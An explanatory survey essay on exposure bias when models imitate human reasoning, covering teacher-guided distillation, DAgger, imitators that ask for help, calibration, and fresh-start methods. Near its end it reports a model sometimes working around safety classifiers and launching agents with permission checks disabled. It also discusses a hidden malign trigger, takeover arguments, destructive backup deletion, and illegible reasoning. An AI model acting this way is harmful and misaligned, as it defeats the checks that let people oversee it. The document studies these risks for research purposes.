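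Later in the original chain, after repeating the contradiction several times, the student got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. When the teacher took over at this point, all five of its greedy attempts fell into the same loop. With random sampling, it made progress in 34 of 50 attempts, compared with the student's 10. Pipis and colleagues suggest that the confused history may have made the teacher's own text more confused. Two problems are too few to show how common this is, but they are consistent with the larger experiments, which suggest that a teacher can often repair a recent mistake but does worse the longer the student has built on it.

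### When the teacher goes along with the mistake

*Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher's predictions after a wrong line of reasoning as a mixture of two tendencies, one to continue consistently with the error and one to turn back. In a repetition loop, the first tendency dominates. The teacher then predicts nearly the same next token as the student, so its scores don't train the student to stop repeating.

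Agreement between teacher and student is a poor sign that the guidance is good. In *O2PD*, Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher and student disagreed most near the start of the student's answers and less later on. Yet the later the teacher took over from the student, the less likely it was to reach the right answer. Part of this decline is unavoidable, since a teacher that takes over near the end has little left to change.

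*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) reports a similar mismatch during training. The researchers trained an already capable student only on problems it currently failed. Its predictions moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy on new problems fell. The researchers suspect that the teacher's predictions after a wrong step reinforced the student's error.

Zu and colleagues respond by training only on the first 20% of each student answer. This and a change in how they compare the teacher's and student's probabilities beat ordinary on-policy distillation by up to 5.3 percentage points. *Pass the Baton* (2026) lists other remedies, including having the teacher rewrite the student's chain and mixing the two models' text token by token. All of these methods keep the teacher away from badly flawed text, but cutting chains short also gives the student no direct help with the late states where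 long reasoning tends to fail.

### Going back to the last sound step

The method in *Backtracking When It Strays* shows the student its own bad states without asking the teacher to continue from them. It has four stages:

1. **Monitor.** The student writes its chain one step at a time, and the teacher scores each step by how probable it finds the tokens.
2. **Go back.** If a score falls below a threshold, a program searches the chain so far for the largest drop in score from one step to the next. The step before the drop must have passed its own threshold.
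3. **Continue.** The teacher writes the rest of the solution from just before the drop, without seeing the steps that followed.
4. **Join.** The training example consists of the student's chain, including the rejected step, followed by the word "However" and the teacher's continuation.

For a step of n tokens, the score V and the threshold γ are

$$V = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{\text{teacher}}(i)\right), \qquad \gamma = \gamma_0\, e^{-\alpha H}$$

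$p_{\text{teacher}}(i)$ is the teacher's probability for the student's i-th token, and H is the teacher's uncertainty about the next token. The constants $\gamma_0$ and α set how strict the threshold is. When the teacher spreads its probability over several continuations, H is high and the threshold falls, so a wider range of student tokens can meet it.

In one of the paper's examples, the student must find the minimum of x² − 2x for x between −2 and a. Its first four steps score 0.54, 0.86, 0.61 and 0.41, and the fourth is below its threshold of 0.48. The score drops most between the second and third steps, by 0.25, so the teacher continues from the end of the second step, where the student had found that the curve is lowest at x = 1. The teacher then explains that the minimum is −1 if a is at least 1, and a² − 2a otherwise.

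However, the rejected step was sound. The student had written that it needed to determine whether a was at least 1, and the teacher went on to answer that question. The score measures how likely the teacher is to write a step, so a correct but unusual step can score too low and be rejected. When that happens, the student learns to write "However" after a sound step.

The paper reports an average improvement of roughly 3%, but the gain varied with the teacher. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the 4B student averaged 66.6% on the mathematics tests, compared with 59.4% under the best version of a rival method in which the teacher immediately replaces each rejected step. With gpt-oss-120b as the teacher, the figures were 77.6% and 75.1%. Going back seems to matter, because without it the single-attempt accuracy of the student taught by Qwen3-32B fell from 34.2% to 30.8% on the 2024 AIME contest.

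In ordinary on-policy distillation, the teacher scores everything the student writes, so reversed exposure bias should hurt it most. The researchers compared ordinary distillation with their method using an 8B teacher and a 1.7B student.

| Test | Standard fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 18.8% | 32.9% | 33.8% |
| AIME 2025 | 21.3% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
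| MATH500 | 69.0% | 79.2% | 79.0% |

Each AIME score comes from eight attempts at each of 30 problems, so the two AIME gaps between the last two columns amount to two and three more right answers out of 240. The guidance that was supposed to be unreliable trained the student about as well as the repaired guidance. Li and colleagues' software agents also improved when a teacher labeled every state, although the teacher took many of those turns itself. Reversed exposure bias clearly lowers a teacher's accuracy on long, wrong chains, but the comparison gives little reason to think it usually ruins training. Backtracking still has practical advantages because it needs less memory and works when the teacher and student divide text into different tokens.

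### People labeling a robot's mistakes

A human expert's labels may be unreliable. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten Berkeley students teach a robot arm to push one object clear of three others. Each student trained two versions of the robot, both starting from 20 demonstrations given with a game controller. One version then learned from 40 more demonstrations. To train the other, as in DAgger, the student watched half-speed videos of 40 of the robot's own runs and used a mouse to show how it should have moved.

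The robot succeeded about 60% of the time after learning only from demonstrations and 40% after learning partly from labels. One reason was that its own runs had taken it into awkward positions that required complicated recoveries. People also found the labeling hard. Laskey and colleagues asked five participants to demonstrate the task again and then reproduce their own movements in the labeling program. Their labels correlated with their actual movements at 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it.

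Written reasoning should be easier to label in some ways, since a sentence doesn't change while someone labels it and the labeler doesn't have to specify a movement to the millimeter. But the participants also had to recommend an action without seeing where it led, and someone who supplies one line of another person's argument has the same problem. People often discover that a line is unhelpful only when they try to write the next few.

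In simulations with a flawless expert, DAgger beat training on demonstrations when the imitator was a simple linear model, and the two did equally well when the imitator was flexible enough to copy the expert. Laskey and colleagues also proved that with a limited imitator, DAgger can settle on a bad policy however much data it gets, in a case where demonstrations would lead to the best one. Their example is a racing car that reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy one. If an early imitator takes the muddy road, the expert marks that turn as wrong once, then gives many labels on how best to drive through mud.

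If a student chooses a hopeless approach to a proof and follows it for 200 lines, an expert who labels every line might point out the wrong approach once and then only help with the algebra on the other 199 lines. A better label for those later lines would be "abandon this approach", but the expert would have to recognize that the approach is hopeless and not just unfinished.

### Judging a step and supplying the next one

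People have graded far more model-written steps than they have corrected. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions to mathematics problems, or about 11 per solution. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and labelers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. OpenAI trained a second model on these labels to grade steps. When this model chose among many solutions to each test problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of the problems.

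At first, labelers could write a step themselves if all the model's suggestions were bad, and the model would continue from there. This came close to what DAgger requires, but it worked poorly. Many solutions consisted of reasonable statements that made little progress toward an answer, and others needed constant correction. OpenAI then switched to complete solutions written in advance, and labelers stopped grading at the first bad step.

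Stopping there kept the work manageable and was enough to train a grader, but it left most of the collection without human judgments about what a model does after a mistake. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes a similar procedure, in which people marked the first significant error and every later step was automatically labeled incorrect. In the ledger, a line that repairs the wrong subtotal would get the same label as a line that ignores it.

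People still write corrections for some datasets. For *ToolComp* (2025), a test of models that use several tools, annotators judged each step and rewrote any wrong one before the model continued. The finished chain is correct, but each correction replaces the mistake, so the model never has to continue with the mistake in its context.

More recently, researchers have used models to label steps and people to check a sample. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), people changed 46 of 450 such labels. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains models to search for information and answer questions, the researchers graded 50 chains themselves and agreed with the labeling model on 84% of steps. They also compared the model's labels with those of a stronger model, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82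 for answers but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, where the graders had to decide whether a thought added anything useful. These reasoning steps made up just 10% of the comparison, but they matter most for imitating a train of thought.

Judging a step is easier than supplying the next one because the judge doesn't need a plan for the rest of the solution. On a problem that nobody has solved, an expert may see that line 40 doesn't follow from line 39 without knowing what line 40 should be. Training on the expert's grade can make the bad line less likely, but DAgger requires the expert to supply the line that should replace it.

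### The labor for a chain of 1,000 steps

For a rough estimate, suppose an expert needs 30 seconds to judge a step and three minutes to write a good next one, and that 1% of the imitator's steps are wrong. These times are guesses, and hard mathematics could take much longer.

| Task | Steps labeled | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Judge steps until the first mistake | about 100 | 50 minutes |
| Judge every step | 1,000 | 8.3 hours |
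| Write the next step in every state | 1,000 | 50 hours |

Grading only up to the first mistake saves work because graders leave about 900 of a chain's 1,000 steps unread. The 1,085,590 labels in OpenAI's collection would cover only 1,086 chains of this length if every step had a label.

DAgger repeats this work in every round, so five rounds with 100 chains each would take 25,000 hours of writing, or about 12 years of full-time work for one person. The theoretical guarantee requires 1,000 or more rounds when u = 1, so even one chain per round would require at least a million labels and 50,000 hours.

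The expert could label a sample of the states instead. Writing a next step for one state in 20 would take 2.5 hours per chain, but the expert would still have to follow the reasoning in between. Reading the chain at 10 seconds per step would take another 2.8 hours.

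## Can an imitator stop, ask or start afresh on unfamiliar ground?

An imitator needs much less of an expert's time if it asks for help only where its training doesn't determine the next step. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that does this while it works, with no separate training phase. It starts with no information about the expert, so it asks often at first and less as it learns.

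The aim was a guarantee for tasks that can't be restarted. A sales representative who offends a client, for example, can't go back to the first email. Earlier theory, including DAgger's, lets the imitator practice on many separate attempts, with a fresh start after each failure.

### Acting only where the candidates agree

The learner keeps a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a weight for how plausible it is. At every step it does the following:

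1. It picks out the leading candidates. A candidate qualifies if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it.
2. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any leading candidate gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
4. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator, who chooses the action.

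Only the demonstrator's choices change the weights. This avoids the self-delusion in the lever example, where the imitator treated its own random pull as evidence of what the expert knew.

Suppose the ledger imitator has two candidates with equal weight. After a correct subtotal, both assign a 99% probability to a clerk writing another correct one and a 1% probability to a clerk writing a wrong one. Adding the lower of the two candidates' probabilities for each outcome gives 100%, so the imitator never asks at this point. But the candidates give different predictions for what a clerk does after a wrong subtotal.

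| Clerk's next step | Candidate A | Candidate B | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes out the wrong subtotal | 90% | 20% | 20% |
| Carries on | 10% | 80% | 10% |

After writing 4,479 on line 12, the imitator has a 20% chance of striking it out, a 10% chance of carrying on, and a 70% chance of asking a clerk.

If the clerk strikes it out, the odds in favor of A are multiplied by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. After four such answers in a row, the odds are about 410 to 1, and B's weight is 0.24%. With α at 1%, B is no longer a leading candidate, so the imitator behaves like A without asking.

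Until then, the imitator leaves errors uncorrected somewhat more often than a clerk would. If A is the true model, the imitator carries on 10% of the time. It asks 70% of the time, and the clerk carries on in a tenth of those cases, which adds 7%. Errors therefore go uncorrected 17% of the time, compared with 10% for a clerk working alone.

The increase has a simple limit. While the true model is among the leading candidates, the lowest probability for an action can't exceed the true one. If the imitator asks with probability θ, then

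$$P_{\text{imitator}}(a) \le (1+\theta)\,P_{\text{demonstrator}}(a)$$

These factors multiply over a whole chain. Each is close to 1 when the imitator rarely asks, and an action the demonstrator would never take still has a probability of zero.

### What the theorem guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event is very unlikely when the demonstrator acts throughout, its probability when the imitator acts instead has an upper bound, which approaches zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does. The result doesn't require a limit on how bad an event can be, so it can apply to disasters as well as to wrong subtotals. It assumes that the world responds to a step in the same way whoever takes it.

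The true model stays among the leading candidates with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. In the ledger example, this probability is at least 98%.

Queries also become rare, in the sense that the expected sum of the cubes of the asking probabilities is finite. An imitator that asks with probability 1/√t at step t would meet this condition. It would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps and never stop asking.

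In a small simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for a travel agency's three clients, who would quit if the choices clearly didn't match their tastes. It had 531,441 candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit.

The formal guarantee is far weaker than this result. With the simulation's settings, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the sum can't exceed the number of steps. Over 1,000 steps, the limit on a bad event's probability falls below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about $e^{-6\times10^{18}}$. The theorem shows that asking can work in principle, but it gives almost no assurance about any practical system.

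The true demonstrator must also be among the candidates. To cover human behavior, the list could include every computer program, with more weight on shorter ones, but no computer can work through that list exactly. Limiting it to fast programs makes the calculation possible in theory but hopeless in practice. If the true demonstrator is missing, every candidate can predict the same wrong step, and the imitator will take it without asking for help. Choosing α requires an estimate of the true demonstrator's starting weight, and Cohen and colleagues have no general way to make one. The demonstrator must also stay available indefinitely and be able to answer, but an expert can't always continue from someone else's muddled reasoning.

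Practical versions replace the list with a rougher warning sign. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Zhang and Cho in which the imitator asks the expert whenever a second model predicts a large error. In 2021, Hoque and colleagues changed this so that the expert stays in control until the predicted error falls below a second, lower threshold. As a result, the expert labels more steps but is interrupted less often.

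### Can a model tell that it has drifted?

A single language model has no candidates to compare, so it needs some other sign that its training no longer determines the next step. Most experiments instead test its confidence, which is only a rough substitute for familiarity. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence.

A long chain of reasoning might raise a model's confidence without making it more accurate. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, suggest that the opening steps commit a model to a guess, and that later steps mostly support the guess because the model conditions on it. They put 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, including one about a frog that climbs a wall by day and slides back at night, and varied the instructions to call for four different amounts of reasoning.

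| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 95% | 49 |
| Two or three sentences | 73% | 98% | 25 |
| Step by step | 65% | 99% | 34 |
| Several approaches, with checks | 74% | 98% | 25 |

Hiremath and Hiremath conclude that more reasoning can make a model overconfident, but their figures mostly show the opposite. The gap between confidence and accuracy was widest without reasoning and about half as wide with the most reasoning. It grew only between the second and third rows of their table, and that increase could easily be chance because there were so few questions. Only 42% of the responses were usable.

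Their other measure, expected calibration error, averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels. For the longest reasoning they report an error of 0.015, but the overall gap there is 0.245. The error can't be smaller than the overall gap, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) provides better evidence for the worry. In it, models guessed how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in United Nations reports. The longer Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned, the more it overstated the scientists' confidence, and the same happened with expert ratings of cancer hazards. But judging other people's confidence is a different task from judging one's own answer. More information helped far more than more reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the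 right label for 48.7% of the climate statements by reasoning alone and 89.3% with web search, though a search may simply find the report that contains the label.

Thinking seems to help models judge how likely their own answers are to be right. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six thinking models with ordinary versions on six sets of questions. The thinking models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B had a calibration error of 0.129, while a version trained to think had an error of 0.042, even though both got about 72% right.

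Yoon and colleagues also interrupted the thinking at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence rating. The ratings became more accurate as the thinking went on, which didn't happen in ordinary models. Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the thinking made the ratings less accurate. Extra text may therefore help when it tests the answer but do harm when it only elaborates on it.

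An agent on a long task has to judge whether it will succeed before it has an answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, asked a small Qwen agent for its confidence at each step of games and shopping tasks. The score for these ratings is the chance that a step from a successful run is rated higher than a step from a failed run, so guessing scores 0.5. The agent scored near 0.5 at first and 0.68 to 0.85 after training on how its runs had turned out. Ratings this accurate can help decide when to hand over to a person, but they don't show that the agent would recognize trouble in a new kind of task.

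*Last Step Matters* (2026) found that an agent's confidence in the middle of a long research task poorly predicts failure. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so low confidence may relate only to a line the agent is about to drop. The paper recommends letting the agent finish, then trying again if its final confidence is low.

A model's internal activity might give a better signal than its stated confidence. Yuan and colleagues trained a classifier to spot wrong chains, but it uses the activity at the last token, so it can't flag a chain until the chain is complete. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) applies a similar classifier to the intermediate answers within a chain, which could let a program stop the model earlier.

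Agents can also fail to act on evidence of an error that is already in their record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, or about 60 runs, no agent acted on the evidence.

### A million fresh starts

A program can try to prevent unfamiliar states, rather than detect them, by deleting everything the next step doesn't need. In the running-total task, this kept old mistakes from making new ones more likely. Meyerson and colleagues did this at every step of the twenty-disk Towers of Hanoi.

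They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't think at length before answering. The prompt for each move contained the rules, the previous move, the current position and a two-part strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the model was to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it was to make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is. The model returned a move and the resulting position, and the program put both into the next prompt.

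The prompt for the millionth move was therefore about as short as the one for the first. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks increased.

The program accepted an answer once it led every other by three votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree with each other, voting with a required lead of k succeeds with probability

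$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the chance of a perfect run is about 35% with a lead of two votes and 99.9% with a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The program also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model mistook a buried disk for one it could move, found three legal moves where the strategy allows only one, and argued in circles until it ran out of space. Length is a crude sign of drift, but it worked here, and each time the program acted on it, it lost only one answer, because no later step depended on that answer.

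Voting works best when errors are independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model never got the same position wrong twice. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 votes before the right answer won, because the model kept mistaking the bottom disk of a pile for the top one.

### When the deleted text would have helped

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, applied isolated steps and voting to Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two equal rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. The puzzle takes only 195 moves with 13 pieces on each side, but OpenAI's o4-mini failed with more than 11. The model got most steps right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time, often because it left out a piece from a long row of identical ones.

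More voting makes an error at such a step more likely. If the right answer has a probability of 40%, the formula gives it a 23% chance of winning when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and under 2% when the winner needs a lead of ten. A model that sees only the current position also cannot discover an earlier mistake.

GPT-5.2 did better on the hardest move of the 15-piece puzzle when it had written the previous steps itself. It got the move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two or three moves earlier.

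Pushkin and Abbé therefore restored a little context, but only for moves on which the model's answers disagreed. Their program samples several answers for the next move and accepts a unanimous one. Otherwise, the model writes out the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one. The program discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made and takes a vote among the rest. With this method, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs, using 4.7 times as many tokens as voting on isolated steps.

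Disagreement among the sampled answers triggers extra care here, much as disagreement leads Cohen and colleagues' learner to ask a question. But answers sampled from one model can share the same mistake. On the 17-piece puzzle, GPT-5.2's 17 sampled answers agreed on a wrong move so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to sample 70 answers instead.

### Fresh starts without a given plan

Both puzzles come with a known plan, and the current position contains nearly everything a solver needs. Unsolved problems may lack both. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which produces a plan, from execution, which carries it out, and their million-step experiment tested only execution. In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1-mini also decided how to split up multiplication problems, with voting on each split. With enough votes, it solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with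 six-digit numbers. But people have known for centuries how to break multiplication into parts.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, tested fresh starts without giving the model a plan. Their program interrupts a model when its context reaches about 8,000 tokens. It keeps the question, the first 100 tokens of thinking and the last 4,000, deletes the rest and lets the model continue. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers, so the model learns to write down, near the end of each stretch, what it will need to continue.

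A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained this way to think for up to 24,000 tokens, did at least as well on contest mathematics as one trained with access to its whole chain of reasoning. Some larger models needed no special training. On a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-120b solved 161 with fresh starts and 159 without. Long reasoning often seems to depend on only a few pages of recent text. Large crosswords were harder, because the words already filled in could take up more text than the program kept.

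Aghajohari and colleagues wanted to save computation, so they didn't test whether removing old mistakes improved the reasoning. A false lemma easily fits into 4,000 tokens, and the deleted text may include the working that would have exposed it. A fresh start also doesn't undo errors outside the model's context, such as the wrong entries in the planning grid. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs.

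## If every step looks familiar, is the whole chain still human reasoning?

Someone who adds two fifty-digit numbers is almost certainly doing a sum that nobody has done before. Each step is still ordinary, because it only adds two digits and perhaps a carry. Similarly, if every line of a proof follows from earlier ones by a valid rule, the conclusion follows too, however long the proof is. People who train models to imitate reasoning steps hope that human thinking in general works like this, so that a chain of familiar steps forms reasoning that people would recognize and accept.

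If every step in a chain is valid, the whole chain is valid, but it may not resemble human reasoning even if every step does. Suppose clerks sometimes round a subtotal to the nearest ten before copying it to a new sheet, and an imitator starts to round on every line. Given a ledger of 400 entries, each for 4, it adds 4 to 0, rounds the result back to 0 and repeats this for every entry, so it reports a total of 0 instead of 1,600. A supervisor who checked one line at a time would find a precedent for each, even though no clerk would have produced the whole sheet.

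Small doubts can add up in a similar way. A writer may reasonably treat a claim as true if it is 95% likely. But if an argument needs 20 such independent claims, the chance that they are all true is only 36%. A careful person could accept every step and still doubt the conclusion. There may also be gaps between the steps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can be coherent from line to line and still skip something critical that only a stronger model could fill in.

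### Where unfamiliar states come from

An imitator can reach an unfamiliar state because it deviates from what a person would write, because the problem is new, or because its chain is longer than any that people have written. Better imitation removes only the deviations, and the guarantees for behavior cloning and DAgger are about reducing them.

A new problem would take a careful person to an unfamiliar state too. A doctor investigating an unknown disease soon has a set of observations unlike any before it, even if she makes no mistakes. An imitator can fit every recorded case perfectly without learning anything definite about how to reason from these new observations. Even a perfect copy of the doctor might get stuck, because she might get stuck herself.

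Length is a separate difficulty. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the model can work coherently over millions of tokens in a single task. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, which would take a person about two years to write at 1,000 words a day. People work on projects for that long, but they leave most of their thinking unwritten, so there is little for a model to imitate. More recordings of human reasoning at ordinary length wouldn't help much. If the task allows it, splitting the work into short pieces can help, as it did for Towers of Hanoi.

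Testers can partly separate these causes. On familiar problems of ordinary length, only the model's own deviations can lead it into unfamiliar states. Making the same problems longer adds the effect of length. In the running-total task, length alone did little harm to the largest models, but the task ran for only a hundred turns, far short of a million tokens. Unsolved problems can't be tested this way because nobody can supply a human chain for comparison.

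### Why closeness on average is not enough

Suppose better imitation makes a model's whole chains very similar to human ones. One measure of similarity is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that people and the model give to any set of chains. With P for people, Q for the model and A for a set of chains, it is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A\,|P(A) - Q(A)|$$

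If the distance is 0.01, a judge who sees one chain, equally likely to come from a person or the model, can identify its source at most 50.5% of the time. Even so, up to 1% of the model's chains could be ones that no person would ever write. If A is the set of all such chains, P(A) is 0, and Q(A) can be as high as 0.01.

The whole-chain guarantee for behavior cloning leaves a similar gap. In the earlier example with 10,000 recorded chains, the squared Hellinger distance was at most 0.0037, which allows up to 3,700 such chains in a million, though the true number could be zero. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about 37 million recorded chains, even with the same short list of candidate models.

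Rare events are also hard to rule out by testing. If one chain in a million is disastrous, someone who reads 1,000 chains has a 0.1% chance of seeing one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, a tester would have to check about 3 million chains and find no disastrous ones.

A low rate can still mean many cases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or launched other agents with permission checks disabled. Monitoring found this in fewer than 0.01% of completions, which could mean almost 100 cases per million. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish users' tasks, not pursuing a goal of its own. Claude isn't a pure imitator, so the figure only illustrates how many cases a low rate can produce.

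An imitator that asks its demonstrator for help can make inhuman steps rarer in theory, if its candidate models include the true one.

### A way back to familiar ground

In an online exchange, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the cryptographer Wei Dai discussed whether a model could stay within what it had learned from people. Christiano imagined a process in which a person first trains an AI. That AI then thinks at length, and its answers become the training targets for its successor. The first AI also chooses the situations in which the successor trains. Eventually, people are no longer involved in the process.

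Dai thought this depended on several doubtful assumptions. Human demonstrations are expensive, so a small number would have to cover every important part of human reasoning. All future tasks would have to break down into pieces like those demonstrated. The AI would also have to find the right breakdown, and Dai didn't see how it could know its own training data well enough to do so. It would also have to predict what situations its successor would face, including ones created by hostile agents. Dai allowed that an AI able to recognize unfamiliar inputs might ask for more training instead.

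Christiano replied that the training data only had to capture a "universal" core of behavior, where the AI's model of a person is competent. He said the AI would need something to point it back toward that core, perhaps a suitable notion of simplicity, but wouldn't need to know exactly what it had trained on. Dai then asked what would happen if the path back crossed an area where the AI had no training.

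Arithmetic supports Christiano's view, since a few rules can break any multiplication into single-digit products and additions. People also have general habits that apply to almost any problem, such as trying a smaller case or asking what they already know. A reasoner that can return to one of these habits doesn't need an earlier example of the particular confusion it is in.

But deciding to simplify is itself a step, and the model has to take it from the unfamiliar state. A simple step can also be the wrong one, as it was for the looping student that kept restating its problem. Qiu and Agarwal's restarts suggest that a model can often return to familiar states, at least on problems that thinking models can usually solve. On an unsolved problem, finding the right way to break it down may be most of the work, so Dai's doubt is stronger there.

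Christiano was also more concerned with preventing malign failures, in which an AI acts against people, than benign ones. He argued that an AI that behaves well in training but turns malign on a particular input must be able to distinguish that input from the training inputs. Researchers might then find the trigger inside the model even if they can't produce the input. His example was a model that kills everyone if it receives a signed order from the pope. Researchers can't forge the signature, but they might see what the model would do if its signature check passed. He didn't expect to prevent all benign failures, which include wrong subtotals and loops.

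### Would a good imitator of people be safe?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An advanced imitator is unlikely to take control and let everyone die, because it is likely to imitate people well and doing this would be an extremely poor imitation.

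The argument depends on how accurately the model imitates people in use. Cohen and Hutter describe a trained network as predicting what people would do "in arbitrary contexts", but training checks its predictions only in recorded ones. In a long chain, the model has to predict from contexts that it wrote itself. A model that practical tests can't distinguish from a person might still do something inhuman once in a million chains. The claim that few people would accept extinction also rests on a plausible judgment about human values, which a model couldn't learn from examples because there is no record of how people behave with total power.

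Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments for the opposite view. In the one closest to exposure bias, from the writer Gwern Branwen, a model starts treating its own recent text as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI, then continues the story. Cohen and Hutter reply that there is no reason the model would favor this explanation over the true one, that people on Earth produced the text, unless someone deliberately sets up such a story.

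That reply works for text that people wrote, but the model wrote this chain itself. As in the lever example, it may treat its own output as evidence about somebody else. Suppose one training text in 100,000 is a story about a rogue AI, and the model drifts into writing sentences that are each ten times as likely in such stories as elsewhere. After five of these sentences, the odds that it is continuing a story are about even.

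Cohen and Hutter also point out that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so an accurate imitation of their stories wouldn't contain a plan that works, even if the model has drifted. This argument is less reassuring about smaller disasters, because plenty of authors could describe a character deleting a company's backups. If the model's text controls a computer, writing the command may be enough to delete real backups.

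Exposure bias alone seems unlikely to cause human extinction. It usually causes loops, lost values and repeated mistakes, whereas taking over the world would require a long series of competent steps. It is a stronger objection to the broader hope that an imitator will keep behaving like a human in every situation.

Most of the other arguments involve a goal-seeking routine that forms inside the model and takes control of its output. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a routine would have no reason to consider effects on the outside world, because it never observes the model's output having any. This is true of behavior cloning. In DAgger and on-policy distillation, the model's output changes its later inputs, although the usual training signal at each step still comes from agreement with the expert. Reinforcement learning can reward an output for its later consequences. Fixing exposure bias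 may therefore weaken this part of the safety argument, especially if it is done with reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning agents trained with reinforcement learning much more dangerous than imitators.

### When the reward isn't human

Reinforcement learning can make a model familiar with the states its own steps lead to, even if those states become unfamiliar to people. The model can then lose its exposure bias while its reasoning becomes less like human reasoning.

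How far reinforcement learning moves a model depends partly on what the model already does. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines models that must decide when to abandon a familiar action after it fails. Before reinforcement learning, they switched about as often as an ideal player who shared their uncertainty. Afterwards, they acted more decisively. But when switching was rare in their original training data, reinforcement learning made it rarer. A run had an even chance of learning to switch if about 35 groups of attempts were expected to succeed.

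As a rough illustration, suppose the same threshold applies to written reasoning, each group contains eight attempts, and a strange kind of chain earns a higher reward. If 1% of the model's chains are of that kind, it would take about 450 groups to get 35 that contain at least one. If the rate is one in a million, it would take over 4 million groups. The threshold varies with the model and training method, but rewards are much more likely to amplify an existing habit than to create one from nothing, so a 1% habit that looked harmless in an imitator could become common.

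Developers often try to limit such changes by penalizing the model for moving away from the imitator it started as. The penalty is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence used in on-policy distillation, with the imitator as the teacher. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty doesn't reliably control an advanced agent when the imitator is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy.

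The rare-event example shows how small the penalty for a large change can be. Suppose 1% of an imitator's chains are ones no person would write, and reinforcement learning makes the model write only those, in their original proportions. Each becomes 100 times as likely, so the penalty is ln 100, or about 4.6 for the whole chain. In a chain of 1,000 tokens, that averages 0.0046 per token. The remaining gap between Li and colleagues' DAgger-trained agents and their teacher was over 20 times as large.

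### Reasoning that people find hard to read

Some reasoning models now write text that no person would. OpenAI's o3 produced passages such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Commenters on the forum post *The Unintelligibility is Ours* cite a measurement in which "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the model's reasoning as in web text. Such odd words were more common when the model answered science questions than in tests for scheming.

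Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), quoted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, reports the result. The foreign words often made sense in their English sentences, and they were more common when the reasoning had broken down into loops.

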